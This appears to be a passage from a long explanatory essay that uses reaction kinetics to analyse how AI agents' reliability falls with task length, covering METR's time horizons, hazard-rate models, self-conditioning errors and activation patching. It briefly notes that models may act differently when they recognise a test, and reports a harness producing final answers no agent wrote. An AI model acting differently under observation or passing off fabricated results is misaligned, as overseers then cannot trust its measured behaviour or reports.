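If C is the share left, its rate of change is −(1/h)/(1 + t/h)² = −C²/h. The total decays exactly like a second-order reaction, although every compound is first order. The fast compounds disappear first, so the remaining mixture reacts ever more slowly. In a real refinery, part of the high order may have other causes, such as compounds competing for space on the catalyst.

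A chemist could detect the false order by measuring initial rates. Diluting the original mixture to half its concentration halves the initial rate, because each compound is first order, whereas the rate of a true second-order reaction would fall to a quarter. Following the reaction over time gives a different order because the proportions of the compounds change as they react, but not when the mixture is diluted.

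### A half-life for AI agents

The same formula is at the centre of a dispute about AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks in many steps. The research organisation METR gives agents tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It then plots the agents' success rate against the time that people need. METR summarises the result by the 50% horizon, the human time at which an agent succeeds on half the tasks. Its fitted curve is

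success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in the next minute of human time however far it has got. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is the independent-hops model with minutes in place of hops.

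If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. Human performance fitted worse. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, compared with only 0.4% under a constant hazard. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might be an average over people with different abilities. He warned in a footnote that differences between tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

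Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, later found exponential curves on 50 computational maths problems. They sorted the problems into six groups by human solving time and averaged the success rates in each group. Across 22 model configurations, an exponential curve typically accounted for 92% of the variation between groups, although they excluded groups with no successes. They did not take this as strong support for a constant hazard, because solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one good idea, and little work remains after that where a solver could fail.

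In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail:

success = exp(−(t/s)^a)

Here s sets the time scale and a is the shape. The hazard is constant if a = 1, rises with time if a is above 1 and falls if a is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that a was below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. When a is 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

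The choice of curve matters most for tasks that need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 52 seconds of human time, while a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 puts it at 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long. So the data leave even the average success rate on very short tasks uncertain.

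### A falling hazard without any change in the hazard

A falling hazard in the average curve doesn't mean the hazard falls within any task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 10% per minute on hard tasks and 1% per minute on easy ones, with equal numbers of both at every length. The average hazard starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, the agent has a 74% chance of still being on course in an easy task but only a 4% chance in a hard one. Nearly all the surviving attempts are therefore on easy tasks, and the average hazard has dropped to 1.5% per minute.

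METR's curve can arise entirely from averaging over tasks with different constant hazards. When β = 1, the curve is 1/(1 + t/h), the same formula as for the sulfur mixture. An experimenter would see exactly this curve if each task had a constant hazard λ and the hazards followed an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. On this curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is very close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

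Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the general result. Suppose the probability of success on a task of length t is

exp(−Z t^k)

where Z is the difficulty of that task and k is the shape of the hazard within tasks. Tasks differ in Z but share the same k, and the spread of Z is the same at every length. An average curve with METR's formula can then come from any k that is at least β, and from no smaller k. A Weibull curve with shape a can come from any k that is at least a.

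The Weibull case shows why. If we measure task length by u = t^k instead of t, each task's success is e^(−Zu), which has a constant hazard, and the average curve becomes exp(−constant × u^(a/k)). Averaging curves with constant hazards can't produce a rising hazard, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the survivors. So a/k can't exceed 1, which means k must be at least a. Conversely, for any k of at least a, some spread of difficulties produces the average curve.

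A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit on k, the shape within tasks. If all tasks of the same length are equally hard, then k = 0.6 and the hazard falls within each task. If difficulty varies, k could be 1, with a constant hazard, or 2, with a rising one, and the average curve would be identical, so these mechanisms are kinetically equivalent. When Zhao simulated an agent whose hazard was constant within every task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

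As with hops, variation between tasks can hide a rising hazard, but it can't make a hazard appear to rise when it doesn't within any task. An average curve with β above 1 is therefore evidence that the hazard rises within tasks. The sign of this is an 80% horizon longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's older data, the estimate of β is slightly above 1 for OpenAI's o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11), but Zhao gives no margins of error for these figures.

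### Running each task twice

Repeated runs can supply the missing information, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that the agent always succeeded or always failed. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent. The excess suggests that tasks differ a lot in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture.

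Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k. If two runs of the same task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

(exp(−Z t^k))² = exp(−2Z t^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t)^k)

The last expression is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. Plotted against log₂ t, the curve for "both runs succeed" is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k. A constant hazard gives a shift of 1, which is one doubling of task length. The shift is smaller if the hazard rises and larger if it falls.

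For example, if the average curve is 1/(1 + t/h), a single run succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. If the hazard is constant, two runs of the same task both succeed on 1/(1 + 2) = 33% of these tasks. If k = 2, they both succeed on 1/(1 + √2) = 41%. More agreement between runs means that tasks differ more. These greater differences would flatten the average curve, so the hazard within each task has to rise more steeply to produce the same curve.

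Whether the hazard rises or falls with task length can be tested without assuming the formula t^k. Requiring two successes instead of one doubles the total hazard the agent must survive. If the average hazard per minute doesn't rise with length, a single task must be at least twice as long to double the total hazard, so the shift must be at least 1. A shift reliably below 1 therefore counts against both constant and falling hazards.

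### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so they are not independent experiments. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model, with a 95% interval, and repeated the analysis with different selections of tasks and runs.

None of the main analyses gave an interval for 1/k entirely above 1, which would have been evidence of a falling hazard. The hazard could still fall, since many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1, but the average curves can no longer be taken as evidence that it does.

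For the strongest models (50% horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows how many, excluding models with too little data for a reliable interval.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR had timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
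| Only tasks with estimated human times | no reliable estimate | 0 of 6 |

The result for the newer release depends heavily on whether the human times were measured or estimated. Among all the models in that release with enough data, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks together, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Splitting the tasks changes the estimates and probably also widens their intervals, because each group has fewer tasks. Both groups could have a higher median than the combined set if the proportion of estimated times changes with task length, which would be another false result from averaging. Errors in the human times could also explain it, and Zhao could not establish which was responsible.

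The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore fairly consistent in the older release and weak in the newer one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter when four runs must all succeed. Under Zhao's model, this corresponds to a 1/k of about 0.6. Because the analysis used the same METR data, it supports the calculation more than the conclusion.

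### The assumptions behind a rising hazard

Zhao's test assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If METR launched several runs together and a server fault affected all of them, their results would agree more often than the task's difficulty alone would explain. The estimate of 1/k would then be too low, and the hazard would seem to rise when it didn't. Comparing runs from different batches avoids faults that affect one batch, but not problems that affect every batch. In the older release, runs within a batch would need an extra correlation of at least 0.57 to bring any of the five strongest models up to 1/k = 1. That is a large correlation, but the data on those models are too sparse to rule it out.

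The spread of difficulty also has to be the same for short and long tasks. It could differ if METR's long tasks come from different sources than its short ones, and the resulting error could go in either direction. In one of Zhao's invented examples, the true value of 1/k is 0.5 and a changing mix of tasks moves the estimate to 0.70. In another, it moves the estimate to 0.32. Reruns cause a similar problem if experimenters repeat hard tasks more often at some lengths than at others. The method also works only if METR's formula describes the average curve. When Zhao allowed any steadily falling curve, the intervals became too wide to be useful.

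Random errors in the human times make 1/k look larger than it is, so they would tend to hide a rising hazard.

The most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Without it, k can't show what happens as an agent works. METR's data can't test this assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths. The two-hour tasks are different from the one-hour tasks and may be harder from the first minute.

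In the older release, GPT-5's estimate of 1/k is 0.27, so k is about 3.7. With that k, a 99% success rate on a one-hour task would imply 88% on a two-hour task with the same Z and 18% on a four-hour one. If the longer tasks are continuations of the short one, the hazard rises steeply within a task, perhaps because early errors cause later ones. But the success rates would be the same if longer tasks required more skill, and GPT-5 nearly always succeeded below some level of difficulty and nearly always failed above it. The hazard within any one task could then be constant or even falling.

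To separate these explanations, Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping the task at different points. Subramani ran a small experiment of this kind with the question about Einstein's birthplace and its shortened versions.

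## What if the system changes while it is being measured?

A rate law gives a reaction's rate from the current concentrations, regardless of how the mixture reached them. This works only if the law includes everything that affects the rate, and often it doesn't. Some catalysts break down during the reaction, and others have to assemble first, which causes a slow start called an induction period. Products can also speed up a reaction or block it. AI agents raise a similar problem because each step of a long task depends on a record of the earlier steps.

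### Three explanations for one curve

Suppose a catalyst turns A into P, and A starts at 100 millimoles per litre (mM). A chemist follows one run and finds that the rate is always 0.1 × [A] per minute, so it falls from 10 mM per minute at the start to 5 mM per minute when half the A is gone. The reaction looks first order in A.

Two other mechanisms predict exactly the same curve. In both, A saturates the catalyst, so the true order in A is zero. The catalyst might be dying, with a share e^(−0.1t) still active after t minutes:

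rate = 10 e^(−0.1t)

[A] = 100 − ∫₀ᵗ 10 e^(−0.1s) ds = 100 e^(−0.1t)

rate = 0.1[A]

Or the catalyst might survive while P blocks it. If P binds as tightly as A, the share of the catalyst that holds A is [A]/([A] + [P]). Every molecule of A becomes one of P, so the two always add up to 100 mM:

rate = 10[A]/([A] + [P]) = 0.1[A]

More precise data from this run wouldn't help, because the three mechanisms make the same predictions at every moment. The chemist has to reach the same concentration of A by a different route.

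### The same concentrations by a different route

Donna Blackmond described a test of this kind in 2005, as part of a method called reaction progress kinetic analysis. The chemist starts a fresh run at concentrations that the original run reached partway through. If the rate depends only on the concentrations of the starting materials, the two runs should match from that point on. If they don't match, the chemist does a third run, like the fresh one but with the product that the original run had formed by that point added at the start. The table shows the rates, in mM per minute, that the three mechanisms predict at 50 mM of A.

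| Mechanism | Original run, halfway | Fresh run | Fresh run with 50 mM of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order in A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The catalyst dies | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The product blocks the catalyst | 5 | 10 | 5 |

When a reaction has several starting materials, the chemist lowers each by the amount the original run has used up. The difference between any two that react one to one stays the same, so chemists call these "same excess" experiments. If the fresh run is slower than the original, this suggests that the catalyst was still becoming active or that a product speeds up the reaction.

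Initial rates would give the correct order of zero, because fresh runs at 100 and 50 mM would both start at 10 mM per minute whether the catalyst were losing activity or the product were blocking it. But they would not show either problem developing later, a limitation of initial rates in general that Nielsen and Burés (2018) warn about in *Visual kinetic analysis*. They also note that a later starting point for the fresh run makes the test more sensitive but leaves less of the two curves to compare.

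Recent experiments have found both causes. *Bromophosphatation as a Mode of Chiral Phosphoric Acid Catalyst Deactivation* describes a reaction that began with 80 mM of cyclohexene. A fresh run began with 60 mM, and with the other reactants also 20 mM lower, to imitate the point at which a quarter of the cyclohexene had reacted. The fresh run was faster, which the paper attributes to loss of the catalyst. In a related reaction, a fresh run that imitated the halfway point was also faster, but *Surmounting Byproduct Inhibition in an Intermolecular Catalytic Asymmetric Alkene Bromoesterification Reaction* attributes the slowdown to a by-product.

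The mismatch can also be small. In *Alkyl sulfonyl fluorides as ambiphiles in the stereoselective palladium(II)-catalysed cyclopropanation*, the two curves agreed until about half the material had reacted and then separated slightly. Adding the product to the fresh run made no difference, which suggested mild loss of the catalyst.

A mismatch can have causes other than a catalyst or product. The mixture of sulfur compounds described earlier would also fail the test, because the fast-reacting compounds have been used up in the old mixture but not in the fresh one.

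### Adjusting the clock

If the chemist can measure how much catalyst is still active, there is a way to correct the curve. Burés's variable time normalization analysis replaces ordinary time with

adjusted time = sum of [X]^γ × Δt

where X is the catalyst or any other ingredient, and Δt is the short interval between measurements. Chemists try different values of γ until runs with different amounts of X fall on the same curve, and that value is the order in X. They usually judge the match by eye, so the method has no standard error.

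For the dying catalyst in the example, a minute with half the catalyst left counts as half a minute. The first 6.9 minutes, in which half the catalyst dies, become 5 minutes of adjusted time. Plotted against adjusted time, [A] falls in a straight line from 100 mM at 10 mM per adjusted minute, as expected for a zero-order reaction.

*Kinetic Treatments for Catalyst Activation and Deactivation Processes* (Martínez‐Carrión, Howlett and colleagues, 2019) corrects for changes in the amount of active catalyst in two real reactions. With very little catalyst, the first reaction looked roughly first order and stopped before the starting material ran out. The researchers measured the active catalyst during the run and adjusted the time scale to account for it. The curve became an almost perfectly straight line, which showed that the order was zero, as earlier work with more catalyst had suggested.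 In the second reaction, where the catalyst had to assemble from three parts, the same correction removed the induction period and left a simple first-order curve.

Conversely, they used known orders to estimate how much catalyst was active at each moment. The estimates agreed well with the measurements, but they were only percentages because the curve doesn't show the absolute amount. If the assumed orders are wrong, the estimates will be too. A chemist can therefore use a single run to find either the orders or how the active catalyst changed, but only if the other is already known.

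### Three situations with a language model

A single fresh query is easier to measure cleanly than a reaction in a flask. The model's weights do not change while it answers, however many times the query is repeated, and nothing carries over from the previous question unless the experimenter or the provider puts it in the prompt. The experiments on hops and filler mostly used queries of this kind, so their problems have other causes.

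In a long run, the model's output becomes part of its input, so its accuracy at step 100 may depend on what it wrote in the first 99 steps. A measured order in task length then combines the effect of more steps with the effect of a longer and possibly worse input.

In the third situation, the system changes between measurements. A company that serves a model over the internet can change the model's weights or settings without changing its name, so two scores from different weeks may come from different systems.

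### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied long runs with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. This let them measure accuracy on each turn separately from success over the whole run.

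The first tests covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. A model that does so within 15 turns must average no more than about 95.5% per turn.

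Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it could each explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is much better evidence that mistakes cause later mistakes than a correlation between the two, which could arise because some runs are harder.

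Increasing model size helped with longer histories but not with errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, yet their accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors rose.

Errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models that were prompted to write out their steps, but they did not affect Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text, because it rewards success at the task. They also suggest that the model may have treated each turn more independently because the reasoning from earlier turns was missing from the conversation.

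Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total helped some of them early on, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, and it is easy here because the next step needs only the latest total. Many real tasks, however, depend on information from much earlier.

When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions constant but divided them differently between turns, accuracy changed, and the best division varied from model to model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large ones. "Task length" therefore combines at least two inputs, and the reaction order measured by adding turns may differ from the one measured by adding work to each turn.

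If a single mistake counts as failure, self-conditioning can't raise the hazard discussed earlier, because every run that has not yet failed has an error-free history. It therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B had failed in most runs by turn 15. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that continue after a mistake, where the outcome depends on whether the agent recovers.

### Longer runs on realistic tasks

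Realistic tasks are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran 10 open models on 396 tasks, usually three times with each of two sets of supporting software, totaling 23,392 runs. The tasks ranged from less than five minutes of human work to more than two hours. On programming tasks, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing tasks, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

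If long runs always made agents less reliable, agents should have become less reliable at document processing too. But human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do, and Khanal and colleagues note that the two can diverge between kinds of work. The long tasks were also different tasks from the short ones, as in METR's data.

The comparison of supporting software is better controlled, because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without a memory of earlier events. For all 10 models, memory either lowered the share of work completed on long tasks or made no difference. Self-conditioning could explain this if the memory preserved mistakes, but the extra text could also explain it.

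Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, by checking for a sudden rise in how varied its tool choices were over five steps. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to more ambitious strategies. The measure may also contribute to these high rates, since an agent that switches tools for good reasons could look incoherent. It would miss an agent stuck repeating one tool, because that agent's choices would not vary.

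In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and record where the damaging error began. The median starting point was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

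None of the responses fully removed the error, but this follows largely from the design and is not strong evidence that agents can't recover. The sample contains only failures, and the protocol recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the end of the run, which excludes any error the agents fully corrected. Some recovery did take place, since in several runs human annotators had blamed a step that the agents went on to repair.

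Claude's judgements also need checking against human ones. In the 88 runs with human labels, Claude placed the error within one step of the label 59% of the time, although Claude and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions.

### How much does recovery matter?

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to study recovery from errors. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. They chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration and did not fit them to data. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

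An approximate formula shows why. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(b + r). Once a run has been going for a while,

chance of failure per step ≈ q × b/(b + r)

With r = 0, every error eventually causes failure. With r = 0.25, only one in six does, so the chance of failure per step is about 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery. Recovery is the factor they changed, but it has no special role in the formula. At r = 0.25, making errors 1% rarer lowers the failure rate by 1%, while making recovery 1% more likely lowers it by about 0.83%. The table shows that preventing five-sixths of the errors would help about as much as all the recovery they added.

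| Steps | 3% errors, no recovery | 3% errors, 25% recovery | 0.5% errors, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 81% | 86% |
| 100 | 11% | 64% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 40% | 41% |

The last two columns would be hard to tell apart in an experiment because success falls with length in nearly the same way in both. One describes an agent that makes many errors and usually corrects them, and the other an agent that makes few errors and never corrects them, so they need different improvements. Planting an error and seeing whether the agent corrects it would distinguish them.

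Observing what happens after natural errors is less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt worse, or the edit may have been difficult from the start.

### Matched histories

Blackmond's test suggests a better experiment. The experimenter chooses a point partway through a task and gives the model the same remaining work with three different histories. The first contains only what the remaining work requires, the second is long and error-free, and the third is the second with planted errors. The accuracies below are invented to show how the results would distinguish between the explanations.

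| What affects the next step | No history | Long clean history | Same history with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither length nor errors | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Length only | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors only | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Length and errors | 99% | 95% | 86% |

A fourth version uses a history the model produced itself. If the model is as accurate with this history as with a planted one containing the same proportion of errors, the planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones. If it is less accurate, its own mistakes may mislead it more because they follow a consistent pattern, while the planted ones were random.

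This test is easier than its chemical counterpart in one respect, because an experimenter can copy a conversation exactly, which a chemist can't do with a half-spent catalyst. If the weights and settings are the same, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for each copy. Each copy must contain the whole text, including any reasoning that the provider hides.

Keeping the remaining work the same is difficult. In the running-total task, the model needs only the latest total and the next number. In a programming task, an early mistake may have damaged files that the agent then has to repair, so the experimenter would have to restore them before comparing histories. A history with no wrong answers can also lead to failure if the plan is faulty. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the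 fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

All the versions also have to use the same tasks. If the error-free histories came only from runs that had gone well, they would come mostly from easier tasks, and the clean version would look better for that reason alone. Matching the histories task by task prevents this mixed-difficulty problem, whereas Zhao's repeated-run test is meant to correct for it statistically.

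Sinha and colleagues have already done much of this with their running totals. When they changed the earlier answers of a model that wrote out its reasoning, the answers no longer agreed with the reasoning before them. This contradiction might have lowered accuracy, so they also tried computer-generated reasoning that matched the altered answers. The errors still reduced accuracy. An obviously artificial history could also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

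### When the served system changes

Even when the text of the questions is matched, a change to the model between tests can distort the comparison. Suppose an experimenter tests two-hop questions one week and three-hop questions the next. The model gets 60% of the two-hop questions right, so if the hops are independent and equally reliable, it should get about 46% of the three-hop questions right. If an update between the two weeks reduces every score by a tenth, the three-hop score will be about 42%. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that a third hop interferes with the others.

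Components outside the model can have even larger effects. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of one set of 58 failed runs, the provider's content filter had rejected a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The people who compiled the runs had blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25. This example does not involve a change over time, but if the provider relaxed the filter, the same agents with the same weights might get different scores.

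The material an agent works on can change too. Khanal and colleagues used live web searches in their research tasks, so they accepted approximate answers because the pages could change.

The simplest protection is to ask two-hop and three-hop questions in random order over the same period, so that a gradual change affects both about equally. The experimenter can also repeat a small set of reference questions at the beginning and end, as a chemist repeats a standard run to check the apparatus. With an open model, the experimenter can keep a copy of the weights and the software and run the same system again years later.

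## Does looking inside the network settle which step limits it?

Better experiments could remove many of the confounds in behavioural data, including mixed difficulty and mismatched histories. But systems that work differently inside can give the same output for every possible input, and no behavioural experiment could tell those systems apart. How much an outsider can learn therefore depends on the kind of system.

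### What inputs and outputs can fix

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem for finite machines, which have a limited number of internal states and move between them in response to inputs. For example, the simplest machine for a lamp with one on/off button has two states. Another machine has four states. It counts presses from 0 to 3, starts again at 0, and lights the lamp whenever the count is odd. Both machines respond identically to every sequence of presses, so no experiment from the outside can tell them apart. Moore showed that such experiments can at best narrow a machine down to a group that all behave identically.

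Even this takes some prior knowledge. A third machine might behave like the first two for a thousand presses and then leave the lamp on forever. An experimenter who stops after 999 presses can't rule out this third machine without knowing an upper limit on the number of states it could have.

For some families of neural networks, inputs and outputs reveal much more. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel consider networks in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the whole previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the S-shaped function tanh(x/2). They sketch a proof that the complete output function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the weights and constants, except for two kinds of change that leave the output the same. One is reordering the units in a hidden layer. The other is reversing the signs of a hidden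 unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights, which has no effect because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The full proof is in Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

Randomly chosen weights would almost always meet the theorem's conditions. No weight or constant may be zero, the constants within a layer must differ in absolute size, and certain ratios of weights must not equal simple fractions. Some such conditions are unavoidable. If two units have the same incoming weights and the same constant, their outputs are always equal, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the network's output. Outgoing weights of 1 and 4 would then be indistinguishable from 2 and 3.

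The proof extends the output function to complex numbers, where tanh(x/2) becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The first layer therefore produces regular rows of these points, and each later layer adds infinitely many new ones that crowd around those of the layer before. The levels of crowding give the number of layers, and the spacing gives the weights. The proof requires the exact output function, which no finite set of measurements can supply.

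Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, developed a more practical method for networks whose units output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. Such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one unit switches on or off. With a single input x, for example, the function 2 × max(0, x − 1) is zero up to x = 1 and then climbs with a slope of 2. The crease at x = 1 reveals the unit but not its exact weights, because max(0, 2x − 2), with twice the incoming weight and half the outgoing weight, gives the same output. The weights are therefore recoverable only up to such rescaling and the order of the units.

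With several inputs, the creases of first-layer units are straight, while those of later units bend where they cross the creases of earlier units. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm queries the network to find the straight creases, works out the first layer from them, and uses the bends to find the next layer. In tests, it recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks.

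The theorem assumes that every switch leaves a crease and that the creases of connected units cross. The first assumption can fail if a whole layer outputs zero for some inputs, because switches in earlier layers then have no visible effect. Some networks also have further ambiguities, and not all of these are rare. The method compares slopes between nearby inputs, so noise in the outputs would defeat it.

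Neither theorem covers language models, which have attention as well as simple layers. Their inputs are also separate tokens, so an experimenter can't change one prompt continuously into another to find a crease.

The behavioural data in earlier sections contain far less information than a complete output function. Each reaction order comes from averaged scores, which leave out nearly everything about the individual answers. A score of 60% on 100 questions could come from about 10²⁸ different sets of correct answers, and many networks could produce each set.

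Knowing all the weights would not answer the question either. Anyone who downloads an open model has all its weights but still has to find out which part of the computation limits the model's accuracy.

### Changing one activation at a time

Researchers can record any activation in an open model, replace it with another value, and let the rest of the computation continue, which chemists can't do with most reaction intermediates. Brauer and colleagues replaced activations this way when they copied filler states from one question to another.

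The general technique is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. Suppose the prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which the model correctly completes with "Yoko Ono". The first run uses this prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, perhaps with a different song. The third repeats one of these runs, but with one component's activation copied from the other run.

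Copying a component's corrupted activation into the original run tests whether the model needs that component to answer correctly, while copying its original activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts, and the choice can change which components seem to matter.

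Patching usually replaces an activation completely, whereas a control coefficient describes the effect of a 1% change. A partial patch would come closer:

activation = corrupted + s × (original − corrupted)

Setting s = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and s = 0 is a full patch. The slope of log success against log s, measured at s = 1, is then an estimate of the component's control coefficient. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.80 normally and 0.78 when s = 0.95. The coefficient is

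ln(0.78/0.80) / ln 0.95 = 0.49

If later layers need only a weak signal from a component, reducing s slightly may have no effect, while a full patch, which reduces s to zero, destroys the answer. The full patch shows that the model depends on the component, but not that the component limits its accuracy. In a chain of lookups, for example, every lookup may be essential even if only one ever fails.

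Strengthening a component should test more directly whether it is the limiting step, provided the change improves the component's output. Raising s above 1 makes an activation larger but not necessarily better. If the model has retrieved the wrong performer, a stronger activation may only raise the probability of the wrong spouse. A better test is to insert the activation that a successful lookup would have produced, such as one saved from another question about the same person, and count how many failed questions the model then answers correctly.

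### Components with a backup

Removing a component may have little effect because another component takes over its function. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this backup behaviour in language models, and give it as one reason many connections seem dispensable when researchers remove them one at a time.

Suppose component A retrieves the right fact for 90% of questions and a wrong one for the rest. Component B acts only when A outputs nothing, and would be right 88% of the time. Removing A lowers the model's accuracy only from 90% to 88%, so A looks unimportant. Yet A produces every answer in normal use, and perfecting it would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points.

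A small reduction in A's activation might avoid the problem, because B would stay inactive. But if B compensates in proportion to any reduction in A, a small change would be as misleading as a full removal. Removing A and B together would reveal the backup, but the researcher has to know which pair to remove. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups could also back each other up.

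### Does the first hop come too late?

Two-hop questions are a good test of these methods because researchers have studied them from both outside and inside the network. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They collected 82,020 questions like the one about *Imagine* and tried to exclude those that a model could answer from only part of the prompt. For each model, they then selected between 202 and 595 failures in which the model had answered each hop correctly on its own, so a lack of knowledge couldn't explain these failures.

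They used a method called Patchscopes to find out when the intermediate answer (here, John Lennon) appears. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a blank entry. If the activation represents John Lennon, the model should continue with a description of him.

The intermediate answer usually appeared in early layers, at the position where the first hop's wording ends. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last position of the prompt. In the 32-layer model LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer was first readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and 11.9 when it failed. Biran and colleagues concluded that when the first hop finishes late, the second hop may have to run in layers that no longer have the knowledge it needs.

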